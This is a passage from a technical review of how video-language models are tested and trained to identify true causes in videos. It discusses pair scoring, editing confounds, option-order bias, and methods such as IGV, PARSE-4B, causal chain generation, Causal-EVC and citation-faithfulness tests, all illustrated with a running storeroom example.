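A model that always gives the same answer can do well on some of these tests. If it always chooses the nudge, it will show no salience pull and answer four of the six versions correctly. Scoring by pairs, as in DyBench, prevents this because the model must be right about both of two clips that share a question and options but have different correct answers.

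For *N* pairs with right answers y_A and y_B and model answers ŷ_A and ŷ_B, Yang and colleagues define

PairAcc = (1/N) Σ 1[ŷ_A = y_A] · 1[ŷ_B = y_B]

Each bracketed term is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. A model that gives the same answer for both clips in a pair can be right about only one, so the product is always zero. VideoLLM-online, one of the models tested, answered 40.86% of the questions about single videos correctly but got both answers right in only 0.86% of pairs. It gave two different valid answers in 1.71% of pairs.

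The storeroom clip could be paired with one in which the jumper lands on the shelf and the person at the edge squeezes past without touching it. A model that always names the jumping would get half the clips right, but never both clips in a pair. A model that identifies the cause correctly 85% of the time, as in the earlier example, would get both clips right in about 72% of pairs if its errors on the two clips were independent.

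A model that guesses among four options will get one pair in sixteen right on average. In *TwinPast*, uniform guessing would score 17.82%, because many questions have fewer options. The benchmark therefore also counts reversed pairs, in which the model gives each video the other's right answer. If the answers vary for reasons unrelated to the videos, correct and reversed pairs should be equally common, so subtracting the reversed pairs corrects for lucky guesses. Qwen3-VL-8B got 34.00% of pairs right and reversed 4.57%, a difference of 29.43 percentage points.

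Pair scoring catches a model that always gives the same answer only if the two correct answers differ. The nudge is the cause in both the conspicuous and inconspicuous versions of the jumper, so they don't form such a pair. A full test would need pair scoring to show that the model responds when the cause changes, and salience pull to show how much it responds when only the jumper's conspicuousness changes, which shouldn't matter.

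### When the edit changes more than one thing

Like training on edited clips, all of these comparisons assume that only the intended feature changed. But editing may leave a blurred patch where the elbow was, and a model could react to the blur. Removing an event can also change what should happen afterwards. Without the nudge, the shelf should stay up, so a clip that hides the nudge but keeps the fall shows a fall with no visible cause. That clip is suitable for testing whether the model reports that evidence is missing, but not for asking what would have happened without the nudge.

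*VOID* (2026) describes a system that removes an object from a video along with its physical effects on other objects. For filmed videos, there is no footage of what would have happened without the object, so the researchers asked 25 people to choose the most realistic of seven models' outputs and also had three video-language models judge them. These judgements can show that an edit looks plausible, but a plausible video may still get the physics wrong.

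Models that generate video have a similar weakness. In *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026), the video generator LTX-Video-13B scored 0.51 to 0.57 for keeping the scene consistent but only 0.06 to 0.11 for showing the right causal steps. A generated clip of a storeroom might look right even though the shelf falls before the elbow reaches it.

Automatic checks catch some bad edits. *CounterVid* (2026) uses a model to propose alternative actions for a scene, then discards those that require objects missing from the scene or barely differ from another proposal. *Taming Hallucinations* (2025) has several models vote on whether an edit succeeded. But models that can't detect a brief nudge can't confirm that an editor has removed it, so people need to check the contact frame by frame.

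*MoHallBench* (2026) avoids editing by using a similar clip from the same video, with nearly the same people, objects and background but without the action in question. Human checkers then verify the match. The clips look natural, but the researchers can't choose exactly what differs between them. Staging the storeroom scene several times with actors would give more control. Simulation would give the most, but its footage would be less realistic.

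The order of the answer options can bias the results even if the clips are perfect. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) measured this bias on multiple-choice questions about long videos. On EgoSchema, which has five options, the small model Phi-3.5-Vision chose option A 4.4 percentage points more often than A was correct when it received 16 frames, and 8.0 points more often with 48. It chose the last option only 13.4% of the time, although that option was correct 23.4% of the time. The more capable models' rate of choosing option A was within 1.4 points of how often A was correct, but they also tended to avoid the last option.

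If the jumping were always option A, a model's tendency to choose A would look like a preference for the jumper. Subtracting the two rates in salience pull removes a constant preference for A, but not one that grows on clips that are harder for the model. Researchers can control for this by asking each question four times and rotating the options so that every event appears once under each letter.

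## Whether making models locate the cause removes the shortcut

An outcome reward is the same for every right answer, but a reward for citing the right evidence can separate some of them. For example, the jumper in a matched clip might wave for ten seconds and land on the shelf in the last half-second. Two models both name the jumper, but one cites all ten seconds and the other cites only the final second. Scored by overlap in time, as on CaST-Bench, the first citation gets 0.05 and the second 0.5. Training that rewarded citations would favour the second model, even though both answers are right and the salient action is the cause.

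Making a model locate the cause may not remove the shortcut, because a model that picks the largest movement as its answer can also pick it as its evidence. Only labels that mark the true cause would correct this, and they are expensive. Models are also poor at grounding to begin with, and the best average grounding score on CaST-Bench was 4.31%.

### Keeping the cause and swapping the rest

The idea of making a model find the decisive part of a video predates today's video-language models. *Invariant Grounding for Video Question Answering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) starts from the problem that models can use the background as a shortcut. Most training videos that showed a running track had the answer "race", so a model might answer "race" even when a man at a track was jumping.

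Their causal graph has five variables. The video V divides into a causal scene C, which matters for the question Q, and a remainder T, which doesn't. The question helps to determine which part is C, and the answer A depends only on C and Q. But C and T can occur together for other reasons, for instance because people often film jumps at tracks, and this lets T predict A without affecting it. If the graph is right, then

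A ⊥ T | C, Q

Once the causal scene and the question are known, the rest of the video adds no information about the answer. If the track is replaced with clouds or sea, the answer should still be "jump".

The training method, IGV, turns this condition into a test that the model has to pass. One module assigns each clip of the video to an estimated causal scene ĉ or an estimated remainder t̂. Another keeps ĉ and replaces t̂ with clips from other training videos, which gives an altered video v*. The question-answering model f then answers three times, and training minimises

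L = XE(f(ĉ, q), a) + λ₁ KL(f(t̂, q) ‖ u) + λ₂ E[KL(f(v*, q) ‖ f(ĉ, q))]

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss, which trains the model to give the right answer a from the causal scene alone. The second pushes the model's answer based on the remainder towards u, an even spread over all possible answers. The third penalises any change in the answer when the remainder changes. No annotator marks the causal clips, so the model has to learn to divide the video in a way that makes all three terms small.

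In the storeroom example, the third term would discourage a model from searching the whole video for the largest movement, because its answer would change whenever a replacement clip contained a larger movement than the jumping. But a model could still take the shortcut by choosing the jumping as its causal scene and naming the jumper whatever surrounds it. Its answer would then not change, and on matched clips it would also be right.

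The second term could make things worse if the video is divided badly. Suppose the nudge ends up in the remainder, and the model gives it a probability of 70% there, with 10% for each of three other answers. The penalty is then 0.45, and it falls to zero only when the nudge no longer gets a higher probability than the other answers. IGV also divides the video only by time. The jumping and the nudge overlap in the storeroom, so a single clip may contain both, and swapping clips would not separate them.

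Wei, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Causal Scene Refinement for Video Question Answering*, added a finer search that picks single frames as well as longer segments. Their method contrasts these with irrelevant scenes from the same video and from other videos. They justify it with front-door adjustment, which estimates a causal effect through an intermediate variable when researchers can't observe what biases the data. Here the intermediate variable is the chosen scenes. If the model chooses the wrong scene, such as the jumping, the adjustment estimates the effect of that scene instead.

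Both papers report better accuracy than earlier methods on general question-answering benchmarks such as NExT-QA. These benchmarks don't sort questions by whether the most conspicuous action was the cause.

### Writing down the events first

Recent models can write out their evidence in words. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Causal Video Reasoning via Multi-Objective Alignment*, trained Factum-4B to list the events of a video before it reasons about them. For each event the model records the time, the people, their actions, the scene and the camera position, along with a description that includes causal links. It then goes through three steps:

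- It searches the list for events relevant to the question and picks a likely time window.
- It checks the events before and after that window for a consistent order of cause and effect, and looks at the frames again.
- It checks that the window fits the whole sequence, and answers.

Two larger models, Qwen3-VL-235B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced the training data, CausalFact-60K. They took turns writing the event lists and judging each other's, and Gemini wrote the reasoning from the lists. People inspected half of the 60,000 annotations. The model first learned to write the lists, then learned the format, then the reasoning, and finally went through reinforcement learning.

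That last stage has to balance competing rewards, because a fuller list leaves less room for reasoning. Standard GRPO adds the rewards together, so two answers with the same total get the same advantage even if one is correct and the other is merely short. The paper's algorithm, P-FAB, chooses new weights for every group of answers:

α* = argmin ‖D̂α‖², with α ≥ 0 and Σα = 1

Each column of D̂ holds one reward's values across all the answers in the group, after subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The weights α* make the combined signal as small as possible, which keeps any single reward from dominating.

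This compromise could hurt on conflict items. Suppose only one answer in eight names the nudge, and it is also the only one that is too long. If the reward for brevity exactly opposes the reward for correctness, the two cancel, and the model learns nothing from its only right answer. Equal fixed weights would have the same effect, but weights that favoured correctness would not.

A later version of the paper calls the model PARSE-4B and the algorithm GRAB, and compares PARSE-4B with its starting point, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct. Scores in the table are percentages. On the first two benchmarks, a model must find when a described event happens, and its answer counts as correct if the predicted and correct intervals overlap by at least half.

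| Version | Charades-TimeLens | ActivityNet-Captions | VideoMME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct | 37.8 | 35.8 | 63.4 |
| Event lists and reasoning, no reinforcement learning | 38.2 | 36.6 | 62.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, no event lists | 37.0 | 34.3 | 60.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, no written reasoning | 34.2 | 31.2 | 57.5 |
| Full method with GRPO | 40.6 | 41.0 | 65.6 |
| Full method with GRAB | 43.4 | 44.2 | 67.7 |

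The full method scores higher than the starting model on all three benchmarks, but the event lists and reasoning barely help without reinforcement learning afterward. Removing the lists lowers the VideoMME score by 6.9 points. That drop may overstate their value, because Gemini wrote the reasoning examples to draw on a list. On NExT-GQA, a benchmark built around "why" and "how" questions, the full method improved on the starting model by only 1.5 points, from 72.1% to 73.6%.

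The lists may favour salient actions. The data pipeline calls for the major events at intervals of roughly 10 to 30 seconds and the salient characters in each. The storeroom clip lasts twelve seconds, so it might become one entry about a person jumping while a shelf falls. The 0.4-second nudge could easily be left out, and the later steps would then start without it. The check on order, like Video-R1's temporal reward, wouldn't reject the jumping. The second look at the frames could recover the nudge, but only if the model looked for an event missing from its own list.

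### Leaving out events that played no part

A model that writes a causal chain faces the opposite demand, because it must leave out some visible events. *From Cause to Effect* introduces causal chain generation, a task in which a model receives a video, a start event and an end event, and writes the steps that connect them. The researchers built one test set of 205 chains from 20 silent short films and another of 1,031 chains from film clips with dialogue.

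Two measures score the result. The first, SODA-Embedding, matches the events a model writes to those in a reference chain by meaning, keeping both in order, and adds up the similarities of the best match. Dividing this sum by the number of written events gives precision, and dividing it by the number of reference events gives recall. The score combines the two. Suppose the reference events are the elbow hitting the shelf and the shelf tipping over, and a model describes each with a similarity of 0.9. If the model also lists the jumping, which matches neither event, precision falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and the combined score from 0.90 to 0.72.

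The second measure, Causal-QA, gives only the written chain to a small language model and asks it multiple-choice questions about the intermediate steps. The researchers kept only questions that the model could answer from the full reference chain but not from the start and end events alone. Leaving out the nudge would lower this score, but adding an irrelevant event won't necessarily lower it, because the facts the model needs are still in the chain.

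The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on 14,175 chains from other films, using supervised fine-tuning, GRPO or both. The GRPO reward combined the two measures with a check on the output format.

| Model | Dialogue clips: chain match | Dialogue clips: questions | Silent films: chain match | Silent films: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with start and end events only | 45.6 | 7.5 | 45.8 | 11.6 |
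| Language model with subtitles, no frames | 52.9 | 20.8 | 45.0 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.6 | 21.5 | 52.7 | 16.5 |
| With supervised fine-tuning | 62.3 | 24.6 | 56.6 | 19.3 |
| With GRPO | 58.9 | 32.2 | 57.2 | 24.9 |
| With both | 63.3 | 29.4 | 57.9 | 22.1 |

On the dialogue clips, the untrained video model scored less than two points higher than a language model given only the subtitles. The silent films are therefore the better test of what a model learns from the picture. Training helped there too, with GRPO raising accuracy by 8.4 points.

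Some of that rise may come from the model learning to write for the small model that reads its chains, because that small model supplies both part of the reward and the test score. GPT-5.6-Luna, a judge that played no part in training, rated the chains from 0 to 5. On the silent films, its average rating rose from 2.41 for the untrained model to 2.55 after supervised fine-tuning and 2.58 after reinforcement learning was added. Most of this small improvement therefore came before the reinforcement learning. The researchers don't report this judge's score for GRPO alone, which had the highest Causal-QA score on the silent films.

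The task comes close to testing the salience shortcut but gives the model too much of the answer. The model is given the start event, which is what set things off. In the storeroom example, it might be told that someone squeezed past the shelf and only have to fill in the nudge. Every model is also given the correct number of events, so it has to decide which events to include but not how many. When the researchers tested their chain-matching measure by inserting a random event into a chain, the altered chain scored lower 87% of the time. A plainly visible event from the same scene, such as the jumping, would be harder to detect than a random one, and counting how often models include such events would make the task a direct test of the shortcut.

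### When motion helps to find a cause

The methods so far try to find the cause despite whatever else is on screen. *CAUSAL-EVC* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead treats movement as a good guide to the cause. Ye, Chen and colleagues built the method to describe videos and the emotions they convey, and they were concerned that backgrounds could mislead a model. For example, a sunny beach could lead it to report joy when a child is crying.

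The method compares each patch of a frame with the same patch in the previous frame. If v is the patch's feature vector, the amount of change is

s = 1 − cos(v_t, v_{t−1})

and the motion value is

m = ReLU((1 − λ)s + λs̄)

where s̄ is the average change over the whole video. Frames with more total motion then get more attention. Within each frame, the method multiplies the features of every patch by its motion value relative to the highest in that frame.

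The average is meant to reduce the effect of camera shake, but the formula adds it instead of subtracting. For any λ between 0 and 1, shake therefore raises every patch's value. The ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has no effect because the sum can't be negative.

In the storeroom, suppose the change is 0.8 for the jumper and 0.2 for the elbow, with an average of 0.1 and λ at 0.5. The motion values are then 0.45 for the jumper and 0.15 for the elbow, so the elbow's features shrink to a third of their strength while the jumper's stay the same. The numbers are invented, but any setting that uses the motion values at all gives the jumper more weight than the elbow.

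Another part of Causal-EVC is meant to stop the model from relying on the background. The model predicts the emotion once from the patches it has marked as causal and once from the remaining patches, and training penalises it for finding the emotion in the remaining ones. As with IGV, this works only if the model has divided the patches correctly. If motion leads it to mark the jumper as causal, training teaches it to ignore the nudge as part of the background.

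Annotated boxes around the causes could correct the division, but motion also influenced the boxes. Ye and colleagues gave a large model 30 frames from each of 2,000 videos, along with the correct emotion, and asked it when the cause appeared. They then found the frame with the most motion in that period, had the model draw a box on it, and used a tracker to follow the boxed object. Motion determined only the frame, not the object, but if the most motion comes a second after the nudge, that frame won't show the nudge. People checked the results for missing or unnecessary frames and regions.

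They also tested whether people could guess the emotion from the background alone. Annotators who didn't know the correct emotion watched the videos with the boxed region blacked out, and the 176 videos on which they guessed wrong form a separate test set. This is a sensible test of reliance on backgrounds, but a region can be necessary for recognising an emotion without containing its cause. For example, blacking out a crying child hides the expression of sadness, whatever made the child cry.

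Ye and colleagues report improving on Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 17.3% in locating causes and 11.8% in emotion accuracy. The Qwen model wasn't trained on their annotations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the motion signal. The 176-video set also doesn't contain irrelevant movements chosen to distract from the cause.

Motion is likely to help when the cause is a sudden change in an otherwise still scene, such as a dog leaping onto a table. It misleads when something irrelevant moves more, and it can't reveal a cause that involves no movement, such as a driver failing to brake. The direction of movement, which DeltaDirect trains a model to detect, could help identify the nudge, but the amount of movement, which Causal-EVC uses, mainly shows that the jumper moved more.

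### Whether answers depend on the cited evidence

A correct citation doesn't show that a model used the evidence, because the model may have chosen its answer first and then found something on screen to match. *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy, 2026) tested this by removing the cited evidence and checking whether the answer changed.

The researchers trained small versions of Qwen2.5-VL (3 billion parameters) and InternVL3 (2 billion) to answer through a chain of short steps. Each step contains a question, an answer, a time span and a bounding box. For CLEVRER, they could derive exact chains from the programs behind the questions. For NExT-QA, which uses real footage, a larger Qwen model that was given the right answer wrote the steps, and an object detector drew the boxes.

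The model first answers with the video intact. It answers again with its own cited boxes blacked out, and a third time with boxes of the same size in random positions on the same frames. Among the answers that were right at first, the cite gap is the share that become wrong in the second condition minus the share that become wrong in the third:

cite gap = f_cited − f_random

The random boxes are a control, like the equal-area masks in TwinPast. A gap of zero means removing the cited evidence did no more damage than removing an equal area elsewhere.

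The table shows the combined results. For the last row, the researchers hid the cited boxes and, in all 16 frames, every object or person named in the chain. The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Test | Models | Wrong after hiding the evidence | Wrong after hiding an equal area elsewhere | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER, cited boxes | 5 | 9.7% | 4.5% | 5.3 points |
| NExT-QA, cited boxes | 5 | 2.3% | 2.1% | 0.3 points |
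| NExT-QA, named things on every frame | 2 | 10.2% | 5.5% | 4.7 points |

On NExT-QA, hiding the cited boxes made almost no difference. Yet according to the detector, the boxes overlapped the named object by at least half in 60% to 62% of the steps, compared with 17% to 19% for random boxes of the same size. Rewarding this kind of overlap would therefore have rewarded citations that the answers hardly depended on.

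Repetition across frames explains part of the result. The models cited about two frames, but the things they named were visible on 14 of the 16, so the information was still available in other frames. Hiding those things on every frame had a much larger effect. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy also point to the training chains. In a sample of 100, 92 only located and described things, and none of their steps addressed a cause. The same steps accompanied both a right option and a wrong one, so they provided little training signal for connecting the box with the answer.

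Unlike most of these objects, the nudge appears briefly and nowhere else, so hiding its box should change the answer if the model used it. The simple version of the test may therefore work better for short causes than it did on NExT-QA.

But a model that picks the most conspicuous action could still pass the test. If it names the jumper because of the large movement and cites the jumper as evidence, hiding the jumper will probably change its answer, while hiding a random patch of storeroom wall won't. The model therefore gets a large cite gap on a matched clip, where its answer is right. The test measures whether the answer depends on the cited evidence, but it doesn't check whether that evidence is the cause.

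A stricter control would hide the other person instead of the wall. This matters on CLEVRER, where the model trained only on NExT-QA chains had a cite gap of 3.0 points, but its boxes rarely matched the objects it named. When the researchers counted only cases where the random box had landed on another object, that model's gap fell to 0.7 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. The gap stayed between 3.4 and 8.3 points for the four models trained with CLEVRER chains.

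### What citations add to training

The same study gives a reason to doubt that writing citations makes a model depend more on the evidence. On CLEVRER, the researchers hid the annotated evidence both from models that write chains and from those that only answer.

| Qwen2.5-VL-3B or InternVL3-2B on CLEVRER | Extra right answers lost when the annotated evidence is hidden |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B before training | 6.3 points |
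| Trained to write chains with citations (5 models) | 6.2 to 9.4 points |
| Trained on the mixed questions with bare answers | 6.7 to 7.1 points |
| GRPO with a reward for the answer only | 9.7 to 11.9 points |

The models that depended most on the evidence had never learned to cite it. This shows that an outcome reward can increase reliance on the right part of the video when the questions require it. It doesn't prove that citations are useless, since the training data and methods differ between rows.

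Training models to write chains also lowered their accuracy on some questions. Given the same mixture of CLEVRER and NExT-QA questions, a model fine-tuned on answers alone judged 90.6% of CLEVRER's options correctly, while one fine-tuned to write chains judged 73.9%. The two did about equally well on NExT-QA. Compared with GRPO training on answers alone, training on CLEVRER chains led to better results on descriptive questions, similar results on explanatory ones, and worse results on predictive and counterfactual ones.

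Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy also tried several direct rewards, including one for accurate boxes and one for steps that the answer needed. None improved accuracy or grounding by more than the normal variation between training runs. Their supervised training already penalized the model for reaching the right answer from a chain with a false step. But to make a step false, they changed its claim and not its box, so the penalty couldn't teach the model to depend on the box.

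Evidence is mixed on whether outcome reward strengthens shortcuts. Wu and colleagues found that GRPO lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on CLEVRER's inferential options by about 11 points. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy saw no such drop with the same base model. They trained it with LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones fixed, so the drop may depend on how much training can change the model.

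All of these experiments used models with 2 or 3 billion parameters. The NExT-QA results come from Qwen alone, and the researchers didn't test any of the published models that cite regions of a video. Larger models might make better use of a reward for evidence, especially if their training chains dealt with causes.

### Which methods faced a misleading action

A method that finds the cause should help most on conflict items, but the published results mainly show average accuracy or how well models locate events.

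| Method | What improved | Closest test to a conflict item |
|---|---|---|
| IGV and Visual Causal Scene Refinement | Accuracy on general video questions | Training against irrelevant clips, without control of salience |
| Factum-4B, later PARSE-4B | Locating events, general accuracy | None with a competing salient action |
| Causal chain generation | Chain quality and causal facts in the chain | Reference chains that leave out irrelevant events |
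| Causal-EVC | Locating emotional causes, emotion accuracy | 176 videos on which the background doesn't reveal the emotion |
| Chains with citations on CLEVRER and NExT-QA | No overall gain in accuracy over bare answers | Hiding cited evidence and comparing it with other objects |

None of these tests pairs a true cause with an irrelevant action that the researchers made more conspicuous. Tests of two methods that don't ask for a written citation came somewhat closer. CLEAR's correction raised accuracy on questions where a short clip suggested the wrong answer. ADPO made models less likely to accept invented causes, but neither test controlled how much anything moved.
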